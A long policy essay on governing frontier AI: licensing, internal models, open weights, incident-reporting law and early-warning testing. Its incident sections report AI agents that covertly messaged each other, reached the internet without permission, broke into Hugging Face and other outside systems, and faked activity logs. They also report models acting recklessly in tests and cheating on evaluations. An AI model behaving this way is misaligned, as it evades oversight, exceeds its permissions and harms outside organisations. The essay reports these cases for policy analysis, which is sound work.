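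Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies have read the framework, but that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up cannot design a model to meet a standard it is not allowed to see. The government has good reasons to keep the hacking tests classified, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and a hostile state could learn from them. Those reasons do not apply to the deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners or the legal basis of the scheme.

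Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. So the dispute is more about the rules for blocking a release than about whether the state should ever be able to block one.

### The case for licensing

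The argument for a licensing law has three premises: some harms are too large for a developer to pay for or a court to repair, reviewers can detect the danger before release, and delaying release does less harm than it prevents.

Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the standard analysis of the first premise. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than the regulator does, and it is cheaper to run because courts act only when harm has occurred. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or might never be sued.

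A hypothetical example shows why a developer's ability to pay matters. A developer with $10 billion in assets is considering a $50 million safeguard that would cut the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The safeguard is worth buying because it reduces expected harm by $100 million. But the developer can lose no more than its $10 billion, so the safeguard reduces its own expected losses by only $5 million, and a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

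Frontier AI fits both of Shavell's reasons for regulation. The damage from a large attack could exceed any company's assets, and victims of an epidemic might never discover that a model had helped cause it. But his comparison supports regulation in general rather than licensing. A government could instead make developers follow safety standards, hold more capital or buy insurance. His point about knowledge also counts against licensing, since a developer knows far more about its model than an official does. Supporters of licensing can reply that a standard is useful only if someone checks that the developer has met it, and that for irreversible harm the check has to happen before release. This reply is convincing for the few models that might cause such harm, but it does not justify licences for ordinary chatbots.

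The second premise is the weakest. Before a medicine goes on sale, its maker usually runs trials that compare patients who take it with patients who do not. The human body changes very little from year to year, so the results remain useful. Most of the dangers of AI have no equivalent trial, and users can give a model new tools the day after it is approved. Governments and private experts tested Fable 5 for thousands of hours, yet within days of its release another company's researchers found a new way past its safeguards. If Anthropic is right that the finding was minor, the episode also shows that officials can overreact to a weak signal.

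However, reviewers do not have to catch every danger. American drug regulators missed the risks of the painkiller Vioxx, which they approved in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Few people concluded that drug trials were pointless. Trials are good at finding common harms, while rarer ones need monitoring after approval. Reviewers of AI models could similarly check for a few dangers that experts know how to test for, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems, without claiming that the models are safe in other respects.

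The third premise can be put as a formula. Leaving out the cost of running it, a review is worth its delay if

q × d × H > c × t

where q is the chance that the model would cause a disaster without the review, d is the share of such disasters that the review would prevent, H is the harm, c is the cost of each day's delay and t is the number of days. Suppose that H is $100 billion, d is one half and each day costs $10 million in lost benefits. A 30-day review costs $300 million, so it is worthwhile only if q is above about 1 in 170. For the 90 days in the May draft, q would have to be above about 1 in 56, and for the 14 days that some in industry wanted, above about 1 in 360. A longer review might of course find more, which would raise d.

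A government that treats the disaster as a bottom line would instead choose the shortest review that brings the risk below its limit.

Research on medicines suggests that delaying approval can do great harm. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962. He attributed most of the fall to the law, though critics pointed out that new drugs also became rarer in other countries. A 1992 law then let the regulator charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson and colleagues estimated that the resulting faster approval saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. By their highest estimate, 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs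 that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

These figures support speeding up reviews rather than abolishing them, but deadlines can also cause problems. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Reviewers under time pressure may approve doubtful cases. Governments reviewing AI should therefore hire enough reviewers before setting a short deadline, which is difficult when few people are qualified and AI companies pay them much more.

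Delay also has different consequences for drugs and models. A patient may die waiting for a drug that has no substitute, while most users of a delayed model can keep using the previous one. But a drug may sell for decades, whereas rivals can overtake a model within months, so a 30-day delay takes up a much larger share of the model's useful life. Delay can also improve or reduce safety, because defenders often need the same model that attackers want.

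Even if all three premises hold, a licensing authority could abuse its power. The James Madison Institute warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety, such as changes to a model's answers about politics. Conner imagines an administration that gives one party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. He also notes that the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models. While the reasons for the June directive remain secret, nobody can rule out retaliation, though the timing does not prove it.

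A law can reduce the danger by limiting the grounds for refusal to listed harms, requiring written reasons and giving the company a quick appeal to a court. The law could also allow the release to go ahead if the authority misses its deadline. These protections would do little where courts are not independent of the government.

### Models that stay inside the company

None of these review systems addresses the harm a model can cause before its developer releases it. The leading companies' internal models are more capable than anything they offer the public, and the Hugging Face break-in began in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

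An internal model can have access to a company's source code, its computers and sometimes the internet, with fewer restrictions than a customer would face. It can also help build its successor. If a thief copied its weights, the model would in effect be released without review. A licensing rule that applies only to release could make these risks worse, because a company could most easily avoid review by using its most dangerous model privately and selling a weaker one.

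The American framework has this gap, at least in its underlying order, because the 30-day period ends when a developer gives the model to partners, and a developer with no plans to do so has no date from which to count. China's filing system also leaves out internal models. The Chinese scholars' draft would cover some of them, because it requires a permit for research and development as well as for providing a service.

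California's SB 53 does apply to internal use. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In the table's terms, this is notification, because the state learns what the company thinks about the risk but cannot tell it to stop. A model might be in use for most of those three months before the summary arrives. Mackenzie Arnold of the research institute LawAI has called for greater visibility into internal deployments, arguing that voluntary reports from companies have proved insufficient.

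A stricter rule would need a new starting point, such as the moment when a company first connects the model to the internet or lets it change important code without a person approving each step. Inspectors could check this in the company's records. Isolated testing would remain free of any waiting period, which matters because a review depends on the evidence from that testing. Starting at training would be too early, because the company does not yet know what the model can do, and starting at any use at all would be too broad, because staff have to run a model to test it.

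### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that the company controlled or could cut off. If the company had published the weights on 9 June, the directive three days later would not have affected copies people had already downloaded. Export controls can still work for open models, but only at certain points before publication or elsewhere in the supply chain, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

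The value of a review depends heavily on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. Suppose that a flaw in a model allows crimes that cost $10 million a day. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after 20 days, the losses total $200 million. If the weights are public and criminals use them for three years, the losses reach about $11 billion, so a reviewer who finds the flaw before release prevents about 55 times as much harm. A fast way to withdraw a hosted model can partly replace approval in advance, but when the weights are to be made public, the decision to publish is the last point at which anyone can act. The World Internet Conference recommends that developers keep the ability to roll back or shut down a system whose harms may be hard to reverse. A developer gives up that ability when it publishes the weights.

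American policy seems to be going the other way. The White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its reviews, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This is reasonable if such models are well behind the frontier, since a review would burden small developers and university researchers for little benefit. But cost is a poor measure of danger, for the same reasons that compute is. A short capability test for every open model above a modest size would be safer than an exemption based on cost.

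Licensing also faces a constitutional problem in the United States. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. If publishing weights counts as speech, a licence to publish is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is still open but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban and prove there that the ban was justified. Similar rules for models would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas in drug approval it falls on the company.

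A developer could also release a model in stages. It would first offer the model as a hosted service, watch for several months how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if nothing serious came up. This would give reviewers evidence from real use while the developer could still withdraw the model. Hosted use would not show how the model behaves without its safeguards, so testers would have to try that themselves before the weights were published. A requirement to release in stages would bind only developers the country can regulate, and waiting would achieve much less if a foreign company published an equally capable model first.

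## Duties to report incidents and disclose risks

A review before release can find only the dangers that someone thought to test for. To learn about the others, governments rely on regular disclosures, employee reports, and reports of serious incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not).

### What each kind of report can reveal

Companies make regular disclosures even when nothing has gone wrong. Examples are the EU's Model Reports and, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes, the public reports that California requires before a developer releases or modifies a frontier model. These documents show what a company believes about its models, so a regulator can compare companies and later check their predictions against events. But a company can only disclose what it already knows, so the documents rarely reveal anything unexpected.

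Serious-incident reports are good evidence about which safeguards failed, but they come too late to prevent the harm they describe, and the largest incidents tend to become public anyway. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) object that a law requiring reports only of deaths or massive damage gives the government little information it would not have learned from the news.

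Near-miss reports show regulators the same kinds of failure that lead to disasters, but earlier and more often. Suppose an industry has 20 dangerous failures a year and one in 100 ends in disaster. A regulator that hears only about disasters would wait five years on average for its first case. If it also heard about near misses, it would have about 20 cases to study in the first year.

Employees can report without going through management, so they can disclose things the company is unlikely to report itself, such as that it ignored a warning or gave the regulator a misleading account. But an employee may see only part of what happened, so the regulator also needs the power to request documents.

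Having more than one source also helps a regulator estimate how much it is missing. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish. If companies report a incidents, employees and outside researchers report b, and c incidents appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / c

For example, if one source found 12 incidents, a second found 10, and 4 appeared in both, the estimated total would be 12 × 10 / 4, or 30. The regulator would know of 18 of these, so about 12 would have gone unreported. This method assumes that the two sources find incidents independently, but conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear in both, so the true total would probably be higher.

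### Definitions and deadlines

| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives it | What is public | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing routinely | EU whistleblower directive, since August 2026 |
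| EU code of practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office | Nothing routinely | The directive, plus a commitment not to retaliate |
| California's SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Staff whose work concerns these risks |
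| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report | General state labour law |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Larger incidents, such as a leak of 1 million people's data or direct losses of 5 million yuan | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for most others | Sector regulator and police, or the Cyberspace Administration | Nothing routinely | Authorities must keep an informant's identity confidential |

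The EU code's deadlines run from the moment a company learns that its model was involved. The first report can be short, but the company then updates it at least every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, is bound only by the Act's vaguer deadline.

The Act also has a separate reporting system for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. According to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, providers report to the authority of the country where the incident happened. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is 10 days after a death and 2 days for the most severe or widespread cases. This system will matter little until the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

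The EU's definition of a reportable incident is too vague, and California's is too narrow. The EU definition uses terms such as "serious harm to property" without giving an amount, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that much of its language is vague. California's definition is more precise, but three of its four categories require actual harm, and one of those three covers only harm that reaches SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The fourth requires no harm, but it applies only if a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

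New York originally defined incidents more broadly. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, an earlier text covered events showing an increased risk of critical harm, including the theft or escape of a model, even if nobody had been hurt. New York has since adopted essentially California's definition but kept a shorter deadline. Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script* that Illinois did the same in SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027.

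China's measures, in force since November 2025, cover computer networks in general. The operator of the affected network must report the incident, so if a developer's model attacks another company, that company may have to report within four hours while the developer may not have to report at all. The measures also do not apply when a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, because no network has been damaged. The 2023 Interim Measures partly fill this gap by requiring AI services to report illegal content and illegal use to the authorities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that required reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025, two months before California passed its law.

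### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July break-in to May. During training, AI agents meant to work separately began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal system, and some agents reached the internet without permission. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents caused an outage, but the managers handling it did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed its tests of the models' hacking skills.

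Within days, agents had entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They obtained limited private data. OpenAI already had monitoring software but was not running it on these tests. According to OpenAI's later analysis, the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

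Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and told law enforcement. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI discovered its agents' activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and published a statement on 21 July calling the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

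If every rule had applied and the deadlines had been counted from 20 July, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July under New York's law, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August under California's law. It made the incident public before all three dates. But a 15-day deadline counted from the team's observations in late May would have passed by mid-June, more than three weeks before the break-in. No law in the table clearly required a report at that point, because nothing serious had happened yet. A duty to report near misses might have led someone at OpenAI to ask what the agents were doing in time to stop them.

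#### Whether OpenAI had to report it in Europe

In August, Küsters argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably fell outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules, which would mean that OpenAI was not obliged to give the AI Office the information it provided. In October, Bastians and Herbosch concluded in Lawfare, a law and policy site, that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

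Küsters's argument is based on the scope of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market, but the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, however, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

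The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and was already available in Europe. OpenAI says that Sol agents repeated one of the exploits and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. The involvement of a model already available in Europe makes the case for a duty to report considerably stronger, but that argument will not apply if the next break-in involves only unreleased models.

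Even if the Act applied, Fischer and Presta think the break-in arguably falls outside its definition of a serious incident, because nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure stopped working. The Commission's guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. But OpenAI signed the code, which expressly covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and an intrusion on this scale seems to be one. As a signatory, OpenAI therefore had good reason to report the break-in, whether or not the Act alone required it.

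高 reported Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Benifei may be only partly right. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of incidents before they became public. Benifei sits in the European Parliament, which does not receive the AI Office's confidential reports, so the Commission could have known when he did not. His complaint is still a fair criticism of how little information people outside the AI Office receive.

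The AI Office later judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient. It sent both companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says it is an open question whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

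#### California and China

On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Only the deception category could apply, and Arnold and Llerena's analysis in July found each of its conditions doubtful. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was not clear that they had tried to hide this. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it, a condition that was arguably met because this test measured hacking skills. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

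On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their investigation, which found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This makes deception much easier to establish. OpenAI also described the incident as a "warning shot" about loss of control, which is some evidence of increased risk, although California's definition requires a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The state's official had spoken before any of this was public. Incident reports exist to provide such evidence, so it makes little sense to require the evidence before a company has to report.

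From January 2027, New York and Illinois would face the same uncertainty, because they use the same definition.

Under China's measures, the company in Hugging Face's position would be the first required to report an attack like this, and only if the damage was large enough. The authorities might hear of a large attack within hours, but they would not learn that a developer's own test had caused it until somebody traced the agents, which in this case took OpenAI until 20 July. The developer would also have to report large enough damage to its own network. Neither duty depends on whether an AI system was out of control.

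### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

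These were probably not serious incidents under the EU Act, because no death, disruption of infrastructure or serious damage is known to have followed. The Act has no category for near misses, so they may have had no legal status under it. It is again uncertain whether the testing exemption applies, because Anthropic intended a simulation but mistakenly ran the test on real organisations.

Under the code, however, breaking into an outside organisation is a cybersecurity breach, and the company should report a serious one within five days. A less serious breach could still be a near miss, which the company must consider when it reviews its risks.

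Under California's rules, the four incidents were neither reportable harm nor a reportable near miss, because nobody was injured and the absence of concealment seems to rule out the deception category. A model that hides a minor breach of its controls could therefore in principle trigger a report, even though one that openly breaks into another company does not. Under China's rules, whether the affected organisations had to report would again depend on the size of the damage.

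All four were near misses in the ordinary sense, though they also did real but limited harm to the organisations concerned. The malicious package is perhaps the clearest near miss, since anyone who installed it could have become a victim. The OECD's media-based monitor of AI incidents uses a broader standard than any of these laws. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classes the Hugging Face break-in as an incident because it compromised the company's infrastructure.

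### A duty to report near misses

The EU code already requires developers to keep track of near misses. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found that the code mentions them in three places. Developers use near misses to identify risks, may have to reassess their safety framework because of one, and have a reason to update a Model Report when one occurs. Model Reports go to the AI Office, so officials may eventually learn of a near miss from an update, but only if the company decides that the event undermines its earlier reasoning. No separate deadline applies.

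*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, recommends that reporting regimes make near-miss reports mandatory and cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements. In most of these cases, no reporting duty clearly applied.

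The main objection to broad reporting duties is that they could produce too many reports. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. If every attempt counted as a near miss, a developer might have thousands of reports to write, and the AI Office would not have the staff to read them. California's emergency office similarly argues that legislators did not intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

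A narrower trigger could address this objection. A developer might have to file a report each time a model enters an outside system without permission, disables monitoring or leaves a closed test environment, but report only quarterly totals for lesser cases. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a short notice during an urgent incident and a full report afterwards. They also favour letting regulators adjust the categories as they learn, because an event that is surprising today may soon be routine.

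### Why companies report too little

A company can only report incidents it has noticed. OpenAI's agents used a dormant German website as a message board for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers exposed the activity before the company announced it, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI's leadership had apparently known for weeks before saying anything publicly. The Commission has not said when OpenAI reported the incident.

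Companies also have a reputational reason to stay quiet about incidents or delay reporting them. Fischer and Presta give two examples. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its own investigation first. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

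Companies also fear liability. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the Commission has repeated this, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This helps companies in dealings with the AI Office, but it does not bind a court hearing a victim's claim or a prosecutor in another country. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in after OpenAI disclosed it. Arnold and Llerena warn that a voluntary system exposes companies that disclose incidents to more scrutiny than those that keep them secret. The immediate risk of prosecution under American criminal law may be small, because the main computer crime statute requires intentional access and it is hard to say who intended an agent's actions.

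Unclear definitions make it easier to act on these motives. OpenAI filed a report about the German website, although TNW and Hennis doubt that the event met the legal definition. It did not file one about RubyGems, a software registry that independent researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted in May. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

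Euractiv took the missing report as a sign that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty narrowly. A named Commission spokesperson confirmed on 7 September, in Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, that OpenAI had reported the German website, so Euractiv's 18 September statement that it had not appears to be wrong or out of date. In mid-September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such events faster and disclosed several more of them.

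### Protection for employees who report

Employees could fill some of these gaps. The AI Office opened an anonymous whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *EU AI Office launches whistleblower tool to report AI Act breaches*. Anyone with a professional connection to a model provider can use the tool in any EU language and upload documents to a secure inbox, according to *EU AI Office opens anonymous reporting channel for AI Act breaches* (2026). Legal protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act began later, in August 2026.

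SB 53 protects employees who report a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. However, the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who repaired the system after the July outage might not qualify, even though they could have seen the most important evidence.

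SB 53 also protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to foreign regulators. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco who wrote to the AI Office would therefore have to rely on European protections, which may not help much in a Californian employment dispute, or on other American laws. Reporting anonymously only partly solves this, because if only five people knew about an event, their employer may easily guess who reported it.

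### How aviation encourages reports

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had almost made the same mistake. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, created in response, has operated since 1976. The US Federal Aviation Administration pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of anything that seemed unsafe. Analysts can call the person for details. They then return the part of the form that identifies the sender, remove any other identifying information, and add the report to a public database. If a hazard is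 urgent, they alert the people who can fix it.

Someone who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days will generally escape a fine or suspension, though crimes, accidents and deliberate violations do not qualify. This limited immunity makes people less afraid of punishment, while confidentiality eases concerns about their reputations. People may report whatever they think matters, which avoids arguments over definitions. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

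Much of this would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Confidentiality works in aviation because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a report about hundreds of agents attacking another AI company would identify OpenAI without naming it. Immunity would also be less useful to the person reporting, because an AI researcher has no licence to lose, as a pilot does, and worries more about being fired. Penalties would fall mainly on the company, so it would need the immunity, and its staff would need separate protection against dismissal.

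Competition also makes it harder to share incident reports, because a detailed account of an AI incident could reveal what an unreleased model can do or how a company trains it. Airlines, by contrast, generally gain no commercial advantage from reading about a rival's near miss. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In late 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that it was unclear how they used the agreement. A government body could receive full reports and pass on only the safety lessons, but there are so few companies that rivals might still work out much of what was withheld.

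Having few developers also makes it easier to study each incident. NASA needs large numbers of reports partly because it cannot investigate each one. A regulator with a few dozen serious AI near misses a year could examine every case in detail, if developers kept complete logs of what their agents did. GovAI therefore wants rules on which data developers must preserve and on identifying which company's agent was responsible.

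Aviation's accident investigations may be a better model for AI than its confidential reports. Küsters notes that independent investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft, so they can investigate accidents before an aircraft goes on sale. US courts cannot admit the investigation board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be frank.

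METR and Redwood Research had much less freedom in their investigation. OpenAI limited them to examining 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed warning signs in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and responded. They could explain much of the agents' behaviour, but not why a warning in May failed to stop an attack in July. GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations after sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, along with checks that the developer has fixed the failures.

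It also suggests trialling safe harbours, which would reduce penalties for companies that report early and candidly. The aviation scheme's limits are a useful model. A safe harbour should exclude deliberate violations and should not protect a company that repeatedly reports the same failure without fixing it. Victims should also keep their right to compensation.

### How many reports governments have received

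No government has published the number of legally required AI incident reports. In Europe, officials have confirmed that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in and the German website incident, and that Anthropic told the Commission about at least one incident. The AI Office has not published any of these reports, and lawyers disagree about whether the law required them.

California has released no count either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout has clearly met the law's definition of an incident, so a lack of reports would not prove that companies are breaking the law. The state's first annual summary is due from January 2027. Because it will be anonymised and combine all incidents, a low number could mean that little went wrong,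 that companies failed to report, or that the law did not cover what happened. China does not publish a separate count of cybersecurity incidents caused by AI.

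## Early warning and emergency response

Incident reports cover only what companies have noticed and disclosed. A government can also look for dangers itself, but the information protects people only if someone acts on it. An early warning system therefore needs four things: a signal that something may be wrong, a judgement about what the signal means, a named person who must act, and an action prepared in advance.

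Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need. A gap at any point could defeat the response:

- No signal: the cloud company sees only a customer who pays on time.
- No judgement: an analyst notices odd traffic, but nobody decides whether it is a theft, a test or an escaped model.
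- No named person: the cybersecurity agency and the AI regulator each assume that the other is dealing with it.
- No prepared action: a minister wants the computers switched off but has no legal power over the cloud company.

OpenAI had a warning sign before the Hugging Face break-in but did not recognise its significance. One team saw unauthorised activity in May, but the managers who handled the outage in July did not know what the agents' messages meant.

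The chain works only if every link works, so it is less reliable than any single link. If each of the four links works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chain works about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Perfect detection would raise this only to 73%.

Responding to an AI emergency may require many things to go right at once. In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a range of imagined AI crises. In some scenarios where humans lost control of a model, up to 12 of the 13 had no substitute. If each of those 12 were 95% reliable and failed independently, all of them would work together only about 54% of the time. Biological scenarios involved far fewer capabilities without a substitute. The ratings are tentative because the researchers made them themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list.

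### Trend testing in Britain

Trend testing repeats the same tests on successive models to find out how fast a capability is growing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it to track models' hacking ability. AISI relies on developers for access to their models, but it runs the tests and interprets the results itself.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests in which models try to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The testers estimated how long each task would take a human expert, and timed real experts on just over a third of the tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

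The difference between the two rates matters for planning. A time horizon of 16 minutes has to double about five times to reach eight hours, which would take 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one. Actual progress was faster than either rate. Less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

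The results do not directly measure danger, because the tasks are self-contained and cover only some of the skills a real attack requires. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what the newest models can do. A more serious problem for early warning is that the longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. Once models complete nearly all the tasks, the test can no longer measure how fast they are improving.

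AISI has built harder tests, including simulated company networks. Two models solved its hardest simulation, which had no deliberately planted flaws, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Soon afterwards, on 1 December 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

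This is most of a working warning system. One state body produced the signal, and another assessed it and advised people what to do, but a water company can ignore that advice. AISI doesn't issue orders either, and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that, until that report came out in December 2025, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Most of the organisations that needed to prepare therefore could not see them.

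Trend testing can also show how long defenders have to prepare. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. If a closed model shows a dangerous skill in January, anyone may be able to download a similarly skilled model between May and August, before a government that needs a year to prepare is ready.

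### A Chinese benchmark

China's industry ministry is backing a state-led benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. Chen (2026) reported on 13 July, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that a research centre under the ministry was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will combine automated stress tests with human oversight, and check for problems such as data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

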